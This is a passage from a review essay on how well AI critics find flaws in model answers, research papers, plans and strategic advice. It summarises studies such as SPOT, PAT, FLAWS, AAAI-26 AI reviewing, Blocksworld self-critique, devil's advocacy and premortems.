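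Critiques could also do better than verdicts at exposing flaws that people don't yet know about. If no programmer knows about a common security hole, people can't label code as having it, so a model trained on their labels won't learn to flag it. A critic might still describe the hole well enough for a programmer to recognise the problem, but this works only if the programmer can confirm it.

Marro and colleagues report evidence that criticizing answers can be much easier than producing them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of their questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on other models' answers. Across the eight models they tested, agreement ranged from 88% to 96%. The stronger model stood in for ground truth, so any mistakes it shared with the critics would count as agreement. High agreement can also hide false alarms, because a critic that rejects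 every answer is right 90% of the time if 90% of the answers are wrong.

### Choosing between honest and misleading answers

Saunders and colleagues used a model's scores for the helpfulness of critiques to tell honest summaries from misleading ones, without having a person check the critiques. Even the best-scoring critiques did this less well than asking the model directly whether each summary had flaws. They concluded that, for this task, a simple version of two-step debate, their name for an answer followed by one critique, would probably work less well than training on people's direct judgments.

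One possible reason is that a longer search is more likely to turn up a convincing objection to a good answer. Suppose that 30% of answers are bad, and that each critique has a 40% chance of sounding convincing if the answer is bad and a 10% chance if it is good. A single convincing critique then raises the chance that the answer is bad to 63%. If the critic makes eight independent attempts, it finds at least one convincing objection to 98% of bad answers and 57% of good ones, so finding one raises the chance to only 43%. Failing to find one becomes much more informative, since an answer that survives all eight attempts has less than a 2% chance of being bad. In practice, the attempts come from the same model and tend to repeat its mistakes, so surviving them is weaker evidence than in this example.

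The comparison may also have favoured the direct question. A model trained on labelers' verdicts can still do well if labelers miss flaws through occasional carelessness, because those mistakes average out over a large training set. But if certain answers fool labelers systematically, the model learns the same mistakes. Saunders and colleagues expect critiques to help more in that case, because people may judge an objection with less bias than the whole answer. There is much less reason to expect this for objections that people can't judge well.

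### Newer evidence on the gap

More recent studies have found different reasons why a model's criticism may omit a problem the model detected. In *RPCBench* (2026), models responded to requests for recommendations, and some of the requests rested on false premises. When a model's written reasoning identified a false premise, its final answer failed to mention it about 27% of the time. In those cases, a judge who could read the reasoning would have seen the objection.

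*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models could recover from errors inserted into their reasoning and still give the right final answer. A simple linear rule could also be used to distinguish the models' internal activity in runs with an inserted error from that in runs without one. But when the models made their own mistakes, they recovered in at most 1.9% of cases. Although this doesn't prove that they had no internal sign of those mistakes, it does mean that a critic's success on inserted errors may be a poor guide to how often it will object to natural ones.

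Training can improve verdicts without improving the reasons given for them. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that critics fine-tuned on examples became much better at judging solutions to competition math problems, but their feedback barely helped another model correct its work. The feedback usually gave the location of the error without explaining how to fix it.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that when they rewarded a critic according to whether another model's revised answer was right, the critic either became too reluctant to recommend changes or pushed for changes to answers that were already correct, depending on the exact reward. In both cases, its verdicts improved on either right or wrong answers and got worse on the other kind. They therefore rewarded the critic first for correct verdicts, and then for both correct verdicts and successful revisions.

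Xi and colleagues trained a small critic by rewarding its verdicts when they were correct. On a set of mathematics problems, its verdicts were 82.8% accurate, compared with 66.5% for a critic that had only learned from example critiques. The lower figure is only slightly better than the 63.1% a critic would have scored by rejecting every answer, since the model being criticised got only 36.9% of the problems right. But rewarding the verdicts required the correct answer to every training problem.

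## What do AI critiques of research find, and what do they miss?

AI critics can learn from an answer key when they train on mathematics problems, but research papers don't have one. Researchers have still tested AI critics on papers in some depth, partly because conferences produce thousands of papers and reviews every year and partly because authors sometimes publicly admit that a result was wrong.

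An AI critic may be good at finding errors that a reader can confirm in the text but poor at judging a paper's importance, so its measured performance can depend on what each study counted as success.

### Errors that someone has recorded

The simplest test is to give a critic papers with known errors and count what it finds:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

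Here $TP$ is the number of reports that match a known error, $FN$ is the number of known errors the critic misses, and $FP$ is the number of reports that match no known error. The share of reports that are false alarms is one minus the precision.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 papers. It includes only errors that the papers' own authors acknowledged. Most are wrong equations or proofs (37), duplicated images (27) or numbers that differ between text, tables and figures (18). A reader with the right training can confirm errors like these from the paper itself.

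The best of the ten models tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the recorded errors, and only 6.1% of its reports, about one in sixteen, matched a recorded error. Some of the other reports could describe real errors that nobody had recorded, but specialists who checked the reports on a few withdrawn papers found only one such error, a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram.

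Some false alarms were much harder to dismiss than others. In a materials science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between a recommended acid concentration of at most 0.016 M and experiments that used 0.2 M. A careful reader can work out that the lower figure described the final mixture and the higher one the acid before mixing. In a mathematics paper that its authors had withdrawn because of a gap in two theorems, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected only to section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. One of o3's objections was a specific, confident claim that the paper misstated a formula from number theory. The formula was stated correctly, but an editor would need a real understanding of several subjects to see that and reject the objection.

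Newer models do much better, at least on proofs. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single attempt. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which Google built on the same model, found 89.7%, or 26 of the 29. PAT divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones. Separate agents check each segment with the whole paper in view, and a final agent merges their reports and searches the web to check that cited papers and theorems exist. In one paper, Gemini alone accepted a false claim about certain linear maps, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

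Part of the rise from 21.1% comes from changes in the test. That figure is o3's score on all of SPOT, including the duplicated images, none of which it found. It found 34.6% of the 48 errors that a reader can detect without looking at figures. Jayaram and colleagues also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, whereas Son and colleagues required the critic to give the right location. A newer model's training data may also have included the withdrawal notices.

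We also don't know how many false alarms came with PAT's 26 correct reports, because the SPOT comparison gives only recall. Jayaram and colleagues point out that if a model raises ten issues per attempt and has a one in ten chance of finding a critical error, someone has to sift through about 100 issues to find it. PAT's final agent is meant to reduce that number, but the comparison does not show by how much.

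Planted errors make larger tests possible. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to plant 713 errors in machine learning papers, each intended to break one of the paper's main claims. The study dropped any error that the model could find again after planting it, so the test is hard by design. Five models then each listed up to ten suspicious passages per paper, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, including the planted error in its list 39.1% of the time, but its first choice was correct only 9% of the time.

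GPT-5 listed about 8.5 passages per paper, so a reader would go through about 22 passages for each planted error found. Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 19.8% of the errors but listed fewer than four passages per paper, or about 19 for each one found. When only the top three passages counted, the two models were much closer, at 19.2% and 15.7%, so most of GPT-5's advantage came from listing more passages. The models only had to point to the right passage, which is easier than explaining what is wrong with it.

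The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tested a wider range of flaws. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that wrote an AI review for each of the 22,977 papers in the conference's full review phase. The system was tested on accepted papers from the previous year with 783 planted flaws. It found 76% of the flaws in correctness and 75% of those in the evaluations, but only 45% of those in significance. The same kind of model, given a single prompt, found 61%, 52% and 26%.

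The system's separate stage for assessing significance found 53% of the significance flaws, so some of its objections disappeared when the system combined everything into one review. Planted significance flaws are probably also easier to find than natural ones, because they are made by changing particular passages, while an unimportant research question affects the whole paper.

| Test | Errors | Critic | Recall | False alarms |
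|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 acknowledged errors of all kinds | o3 | 21.1% | 94% of reports |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 acknowledged errors in proofs and equations | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | 55.2% | No figure with this result |
| Jayaram and colleagues | The same 29 errors | PAT | 89.7% | No figure with this result |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted errors that break a main claim | GPT-5, up to ten passages | 39.1% | About 22 passages to read per error found |
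| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted flaws of five kinds | AAAI-26 review system | 63.9% | No figure with this result |

### How good are human reviewers?

These tests compare AI systems with one another, not with people reviewing the same papers. People miss serious errors too. Each error in SPOT was missed by the researchers who wrote the paper containing it. Xi and colleagues' FLAWS paper cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended accepting the papers.

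Reviewers often don't try to check everything in a paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tells them to examine the core arguments but does not ask them to verify every line. Jayaram and colleagues say that reviewers for STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, rarely check a submission's proofs in full. An AI critic that reads every line can therefore be useful even if a human expert with a week to spend on the paper would have found the same errors.

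Human reviewers also disagree with each other. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that in 2014, and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI critic's agreement or disagreement with one human reviewer therefore doesn't show whether the critic is right.

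### Comparing AI reviews with human ones

Comparisons with human reviews can still show what AI critiques focus on. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) classified the weaknesses and questions in human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, another large AI conference. For each weakness, they recorded whether it concerned something local, such as a missing experimental detail, or something broader, such as the paper's theoretical contribution. They also recorded whether the reviewer supported it with evidence and reasoning.

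Human reviewers more often criticised how a paper framed its scientific contribution, and more of their questions pointed towards an improvement. The AI reviews more often contained requests for deeper explanations, links between several parts of a paper, and criticism set out as an explicit argument. Yang and colleagues then tried a prompt that stressed expert reviewers' concerns, such as whether the problem is important and whether the evidence supports the claims. This narrowed some of the differences, but mainly led to even more links and explicit arguments in the AI reviews.

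The study covers both checkable errors and broad judgments, but it classifies objections by what they do and doesn't assess whether they are correct. A carefully argued false objection would still count as well argued, so the AI reviews' more explicit arguments don't show that their objections were sounder.

Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, looked more directly at judgments of merit. They had Google's Gemini Pro summarise, compare, grade and comment on 246 articles from three leading information systems journals. Its summaries were acceptably reliable, but its grades barely separated better articles from worse ones. Its comments were consistent with each other but hardly insightful. All of these articles had already passed review at good journals, so the results are weak evidence of whether the model would have caught a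 serious error. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 commented on novelty less than a tenth as often as human reviewers did.

### When the reviewers know the question best

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors, who knew much more about the research question than a typical conference reviewer would, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

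The agents had also collected AI reviews. Some came from outside tools, and others from a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Kirgis and colleagues compared the authors' main objections with the last internal review of each paper and found that the two agreed on many of the limitations.

One agent was supposed to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model expects. It tried a few signals from inside the model, and when they failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. The author who reviewed the paper, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The AI review made the same objection, noting that the agent had tested only six statistics of its own design. A reader can confirm this objection fairly easily by comparing what the agent tested with what it claimed.

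The other paper was about personality traits in language models, and both the author and the AI review objected that the agent had chosen the traits by hand. A reader can check this, but needs expertise to decide how much it weakens the conclusion. The AI review of Nguyen's paper also said that the results largely confirmed expectations, so AI critics can at least raise objections about originality.

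Some of the other matches are looser. One author complained that the training data were scarce and that the agent had not justified choosing them. Kirgis and colleagues matched this complaint with an AI comment that one of the findings was close to true by definition. The agent could have fixed one of these problems without fixing the other.

The AI reviews were worse at showing which objections mattered. They listed the problems the authors considered most damaging alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of changing the research. A human reader might have picked out the serious problems, but the agents, acting as both author and judge, did not.

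The verdicts were less informative than the objections. The internal reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, but it usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the original authors rejected outright. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether the internal reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures and more rejections from the AI reviewer.

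### What people do with AI criticism

A correct critique may not change anyone's mind. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment on how people respond to AI criticism, a randomised trial, though the AI criticised human reviews rather than papers. About half of the nearly 45,000 reviews for ICLR 2025 were eligible for AI suggestions to make vague comments more specific, correct misunderstandings or remove unprofessional remarks.

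Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these cases from reviews that incorporated more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result doesn't measure how much the average review improved. The feedback made no significant difference to average scores or how many papers the conference accepted.

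Most of the suggestions were easy for a reviewer to assess. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The AI pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Corrections like this were rare, because the AI had to be certain and quote the passage that showed the mistake. The trial therefore shows that people will act on AI criticism of their writing, but gives little evidence of how they respond to doubtful claims about a paper's science.

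At AAAI-26, the AI did review the papers themselves. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and more senior committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues. The most common complaint in written comments about the pilot was that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty, significance and impact.

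Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and nobody checked the objections against a known answer. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no control group for testing whether the reviews led to better decisions.

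Authors who used PAT before submitting their papers reported larger effects. Google offered it to authors at STOC and at ICML, a machine learning conference, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said it had found a significant gap in their theory, one that took more than an hour to fix. 31% said they had run new experiments because of it. At STOC, 11.6% of 124 respondents reported a significant gap. One author described a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months and took seven or eight pages of changes to fix.

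Authors are unusually good judges of such objections because they know what each step of a proof was supposed to do, and can often see quickly whether the critic has misunderstood it. Only 55.8% of STOC respondents and 64.8% of ICML respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and some reported that PAT had wrongly called a correct argument invalid. An editor would have had a harder time separating the real gaps from the misunderstandings in the same feedback.

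Authors' ability to check AI criticism may partly explain why they acted on it more than AAAI reviewers did. But authors also have more to gain from fixing a paper before the deadline, and those whom PAT had helped may have been more likely to answer Google's survey.

### Which flaws have AI critics been shown to find?

The evidence that AI critiques find real flaws is strongest for wrong steps in proofs and equations. PAT found most of the such errors that authors had acknowledged, and other authors confirmed new ones it found in their unpublished work. A recent model finds about half of the acknowledged errors in a single attempt, but it's still unclear how many false alarms a reader must check to find them.

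There is also reasonable evidence that AI critiques find gaps in experiments, such as a missing comparison or a conclusion that goes further than the results. The AAAI-26 system found three quarters of the planted flaws in evaluations, and many ICML authors considered PAT's suggestions worth new experiments. A reader can usually confirm that something is missing, but it is often harder to tell whether filling the gap would change the conclusion. An author's decision to run a new experiment doesn't show that the old result was wrong.

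AI critics have sometimes raised the right objection about novelty or significance, as in the agents' papers, but nobody has shown that they can reliably tell important work from unimportant work. The lower detection rate at AAAI-26 and the complaints from its reviewers suggest that AI critics are weaker in this area. Human reviewers are also a poor standard for judging novelty and significance, because NeurIPS committees often disagreed.

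Researchers have barely tested AI critics on flaws that a reader can't confirm from the paper. Son and colleagues left out errors that required outside data or code to detect, and only two of their 91 errors concern how an experiment was set up. For FLAWS, Xi and colleagues likewise told models to plant only errors detectable from the text alone. These choices made fair scoring possible, but they excluded flaws such as a hidden confounder that only a new experiment would expose. PAT's 89.7% is therefore very weak evidence of how often an AI critic would be right about such a flaw.

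## Does criticism improve long-horizon plans and strategic advice?

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI criticism improves long-term plans. The best test would be a randomised trial in which researchers collect real plans, give an AI model's objections to a random half of the planners, and compare how the two groups' plans turn out. They wouldn't need to know whether any particular objection was right, because they would be comparing average results. But they would have to wait a long time to see those results, and they would need many plans. If 50% of plans succeed without criticism and 60% succeed with it, a trial needs about 770 plans to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

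Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether AI critiques improve long-horizon plans or strategic advice. Some researchers have tested AI devil's advocates, which argue against the option a group favours, but *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that this work concentrates on tasks with verifiable answers. The rest of the evidence comes from studies of AI critics of much simpler plans, human critics of decisions, and AI models that make forecasts rather than raise objections.

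### Plans with checkable steps

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they match a target arrangement. The hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, so a program can check a plan by following it step by step.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 attempt 100 of these puzzles and criticise its own plans. It wrote a new plan after each objection, until it approved one or had tried 15 times. GPT-4 solved 40 puzzles with a single attempt and 55 with self-criticism. GPT-4 solved 88 when a reliable checking program replaced it as the critic.

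GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so its approval raised the chance that a plan was valid from 55% to only 59%. It rejected eight final plans, seven of them correctly. These figures probably make GPT-4 look worse than it was, because the process stopped as soon as it approved a plan, and the figures leave out any bad plans it rejected before then.

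Later models did much better with more precise instructions. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, told Gemini 1.5 Pro to take each action in turn, look up its conditions, check that they held, and write down the resulting state. They allowed up to ten rounds of criticism, although much of the improvement came in the first round. For the two Blocksworld results, they also took a majority vote over five critiques of each plan.

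| Task | Model | No criticism | Self-criticism | Criticism from a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, tested by Valmeekam and colleagues | GPT-4 | 40% | 55% | 88% |
| Blocksworld, tested by Bohnet and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Difficult parcel deliveries | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

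In the last two rows, most problems stayed unsolved even with a perfect checker, because the model often couldn't write a valid plan after the checker rejected its previous one.

The critic's instructions made a large difference. On a harder set of Blocksworld problems, self-criticism raised the success rate from about 56% to 79.5%. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the puzzle's rules and the instructions to verify each action, and asked the model only to reason through the plan, self-criticism raised the rate by less than two points. The critic's most common mistake was still approving invalid plans.

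Household tasks are closer to everyday planning. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find unnecessary or missing steps in records of people doing chores in a simulated home. In a single pass, o4-mini caught 80% of the steps that the researchers had marked as faulty, and 93% of its objections were correct. DeepSeek-R1 caught only 68%, but all of its objections were correct.

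These models tended to miss inefficiencies when someone picked up an object long before using it. They also raised some false alarms. When someone was setting a table, for example, a model flagged picking up a plate because it failed to recognise that this was the second plate. If models lose track of objects within a single chore, we should be cautious about assuming they can follow dependencies through a five-year plan.

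### Why these results don't carry over to business plans

Gemini could check each Blocksworld action because it had a complete list of conditions and could work out exactly what would happen next. Nobody has such a list for the water-filter company. No rule determines when a distributor will take over the warehouses, and the timing may depend on what happened in the first four steps. For instance, a competitor might respond to the company's arrival by cutting its prices, which would make the distributor less interested.

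A business plan also isn't simply valid or invalid. If each of a plan's ten steps has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is about 35%. A critic could truthfully object that at least one step will probably fail, but the plan may still be the best one available, especially if the company can change course when a step fails. To show that the company should reject the plan, the critic has to compare it with the alternatives, which a Blocksworld critic never has to do.

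### Devil's advocates

Researchers have studied human criticism of decisions for decades. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks the assumptions and reasoning behind a recommendation. Dialectical inquiry also requires a rival recommendation developed from opposing assumptions. Devil's advocacy is closer to a one-round AI critique because the critic only has to object.

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research found both techniques more effective than relying on expert advice without built-in disagreement.

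This is encouraging, but the judgments were often artificial. Schweiger and Finger (1984) point out that much of the research comparing the two techniques asked people to learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues. Researchers know the right answer in such a task, so they can measure whether criticism makes people more accurate. But participants are given the relevant clues, while a company planning five years ahead may not know which clues matter. Schweiger and Finger also describe the earlier findings as equivocal, and their own results suggested that the order in which people saw the material might have affected their answers.

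*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* points out that people assigned to be devil's advocates can struggle to argue for things they don't believe. An AI model may do this more easily, but that also means it can argue fluently against a good plan.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI devil's advocate in a randomised experiment with 138 groups of three people. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates. Every member knew some facts that the others didn't, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. The AI followed the discussion and could summarise it, encourage quiet members to speak, or suggest an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It did not know the facts about the candidates. All three members chose the right candidate in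 56.5% of the groups with AI help and 32.6% of the groups without it.

The experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed to this improvement, because the same groups also received summaries and encouragement. Groups with AI help were also more likely to vote unanimously, and Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all its members agreed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater agreement as well as better judgment.

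The experiment does suggest that a critic could help even when its criticism is wrong. When the AI wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI help. A challenge to the group's favourite may prompt someone to mention a fact that settles the question. This could help a company only if one of its employees already knows that the distributor is unreliable.

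### Premortems

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a way to get people to share their doubts about a plan. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has already failed, and each person separately writes down reasons why. The team then collects the reasons, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

*The premortem*, an online review of the research, recounts one of Klein's examples, in which a team was developing software for military planners. During the premortem, someone who had kept quiet said that the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. An AI critic reading the project plan would not have known about the problem or the shortcut.

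A premortem, like a critic that objects to everything, always produces reasons for failure. Its value therefore depends on whether those reasons lead to useful changes, but researchers have often measured something else.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened. The researchers never assessed whether the reasons were any good, as *The premortem* points out, yet Klein cites the finding as an improvement in people's ability to identify the correct reasons.

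In a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues, 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Premortems lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the students were overconfident, but it could also lead people to abandon a sound plan. The study did not measure how well the plan would have worked.

Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring whether the criticism was correct. In 2016 they gave teams of experienced program managers and engineers 45 minutes to assess a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or brainstorming. A panel scored their work without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check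 whether teams anticipated serious problems that the original planners had missed, and premortem teams did so more often. This was only one project, though, and plausible risks that never occurred in it could have mattered in another.

The best evidence about results comes from *Improving Planning*, a thesis in which 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. The teams used premortems for half of the exercises and a standard military method for the other half. With premortems, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. The cadets had to carry out their plans, but the exercises were short, so they quickly found out what worked.

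Two other experiments in the thesis compared premortems with imagining the worst case. Premortems produced more reasons for failure in one experiment, but the number didn't differ significantly in the other. In both, the two methods led people to think of different kinds of problems. This suggests that the wording of a request for criticism can affect which objections people raise, even when it doesn't affect how many.

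### AI predictions about businesses

An AI model's objection to a business plan usually contains a forecast, for example that customers won't pay the proposed price. Tests of how well models predict business success are therefore relevant, even if the models don't write critiques in them.

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had language models compare business models in pairs and choose the one more likely to succeed. Single answers were unreliable. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports that, in the first of two studies, the most consistent system chose the same business 80.9% of the time when the order was reversed, while Claude 2 did so 42.2% of the time. A person who asks for a single critique may therefore get a verdict that depends partly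 on the order in which they listed the options.

Doshi and colleagues combined many answers from different models, and the resulting rankings correlated at about 0.67 with those of human experts. The combined ranking agreed with the experts on the best business in five of ten industries in the first study and four of ten in the second. Guessing would have matched about two in each. But the studies measured agreement with experts, not whether the businesses succeeded.

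In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), models and people predicted which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. The human predictions had rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.45 with the actual results, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster.

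A track record like this can partly make up for the inability to check an individual prediction. If a judge has no idea which of two similar projects will raise more, learning which one Gemini picked should raise the judge's confidence in that project from 50% to about 79%. That figure is probably a little optimistic, because Gemini was the best of about 20 models on only 30 projects, and the models generally did somewhat worse on a second set. Still, the average score across 19 models in the first test was about 0.51, above the best human score.

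Adding human judgment didn't improve the best model's predictions. When Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini's ranking with the most accurate investor's, the correlation fell to 0.67. A judge who dismisses an AI model's forecasts because they seem implausible could therefore make a worse decision than one who accepts them. This applies only to the forecasts, because the researchers didn't test whether the models' reasons were correct.

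They also caution against applying the result too widely. All the evaluators saw short, standardised summaries, and the outcome depended on how thousands of backers responded, whereas the water-filter company's success depends on how competitors react and how well its own staff carry out the plan. A prediction about year five also has less relevant experience to draw on if the market has changed by then.

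### Giving people AI help with forecasts

Better AI predictions don't necessarily lead to better human decisions. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) reports an experiment in which 348 people predicted which of two startups would be more successful. Some could use a language model. Those who did considered a broader range of factors in less depth and reported more information overload, but their predictions weren't significantly more accurate. The model was a general assistant, so a short critique might have been less overwhelming, but a long list of objections could easily cause the same problem.

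*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that help from AI can make people's forecasts more accurate. In the study, 991 people answered six questions about future events and could consult an AI assistant. One assistant had instructions based on the habits of unusually accurate forecasters. Another was told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened in the past. Both improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28%, compared with a weaker model that didn't offer forecasts.

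Surprisingly, the deliberately biased assistant helped about as much as the good one. One question had an outsized effect on the results, and without it the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the biased one by 29%. With only six questions, it's hard to say which comparison is more representative. People could also ask the assistant for a complete forecast, question it further, or get comments on their own reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of help can improve forecasts, but not how much a single written critique would have contributed.

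### Facts, forecasts and goals

Advice often mixes predictions and value judgments with claims that a judge can check. A critic can help more if it separates its objections to these three kinds of statement.

Suppose a city asks an AI model whether to make its buses free. To keep the example simple, the council cares only about getting people to make more bus trips and about the fares it would lose. Free buses are then worthwhile if

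$$N g v > L,$$

where $N$ is the current number of trips per year, $g$ is the proportional increase, $v$ is what an extra trip is worth to the council, and $L$ is the annual loss in fares. The model starts with 10 million trips, predicts a 25% increase, values each extra trip at \$2 and puts the lost fares at \$4 million. The benefit is \$5 million, so it recommends free buses.

A critic's first objection is factual. The model leaves out season tickets, and the city's accounts show that it would lose \$6 million. The council can confirm this in a few minutes, and it reverses the recommendation.

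The critic also disputes the forecast, arguing that trips will rise by only 15%. It can cite results from similar cities, but the council can't know what will happen in its own. With \$6 million in lost fares, trips would have to rise by 30% to justify the plan. Both forecasts are below that, so the council doesn't need to decide which is right. If the original \$4 million had been correct, the break-even increase would have been 20%, and the choice would have depended on which forecast was right. In that case, the council could try free buses on a few routes, or ask the critic for a dated prediction and later compare it with what happened.

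Finally, the critic objects to the goal, arguing that \$2 per trip is too low a value for helping people without cars get to work. It can calculate that free buses are worthwhile if a trip is worth more than \$2.40 under the model's forecast, or more than \$4 under the critic's, but the council still has to decide how much a trip is worth.

A critic can also point out goals that the council has forgotten, such as reducing traffic. *Generative AI Can Guide Goals, but SMB Strategy Still Requires Human Judgement*, an article from *In Business*, reports on a study of how well AI models list the objectives of a decision. The researchers concluded that AI could suggest objectives that might matter but couldn't yet identify which ones did. Models produced shorter and more logical lists when asked to reason step by step and then revise their lists in response to expert-style criticism.

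Ralph Keeney, who pioneered a method of making decisions by starting with values, looked at two of the AI-generated lists. He thought that both were better than most people could write, but that neither was suitable for a careful decision analysis, which should include only fundamental objectives. In the bus example, a list might include more bus trips, less traffic and cleaner air. If the council wants more bus trips only to reduce traffic, and less traffic only for cleaner air, counting all three would credit free buses with the same benefit three times.

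## Do uncheckable critiques mislead the people who read them?

The council deciding on free buses could confirm one objection from its accounts and show that another made no difference. A judge who can do neither may believe an invalid objection and reject good work, or see only weak objections and trust bad work. The water-filter company might drop a sound plan because a critic claimed, confidently and wrongly, that no distributor would accept the terms. Or, if the critic complains about a rounding error but misses that the distributor is nearly bankrupt, the managers might conclude that the plan has survived serious scrutiny.

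A critic that raises more objections will probably miss fewer real flaws, but it will also give the judge more false ones to believe.

### Catching bugs and inventing them

In tests of CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. But the models that caught more real bugs also reported more bugs that didn't exist.

One of their examples contains both kinds of objection. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT objected that a folder with a similar name would also pass, and a programmer can quickly confirm that "/safedir-old" does. CriticGPT also warned that opening files only for reading could create "unintended vulnerabilities", although nobody had asked for a function that writes to files.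 A programmer can act on the first warning and ignore the second, but someone who can't read code can't tell which one matters.

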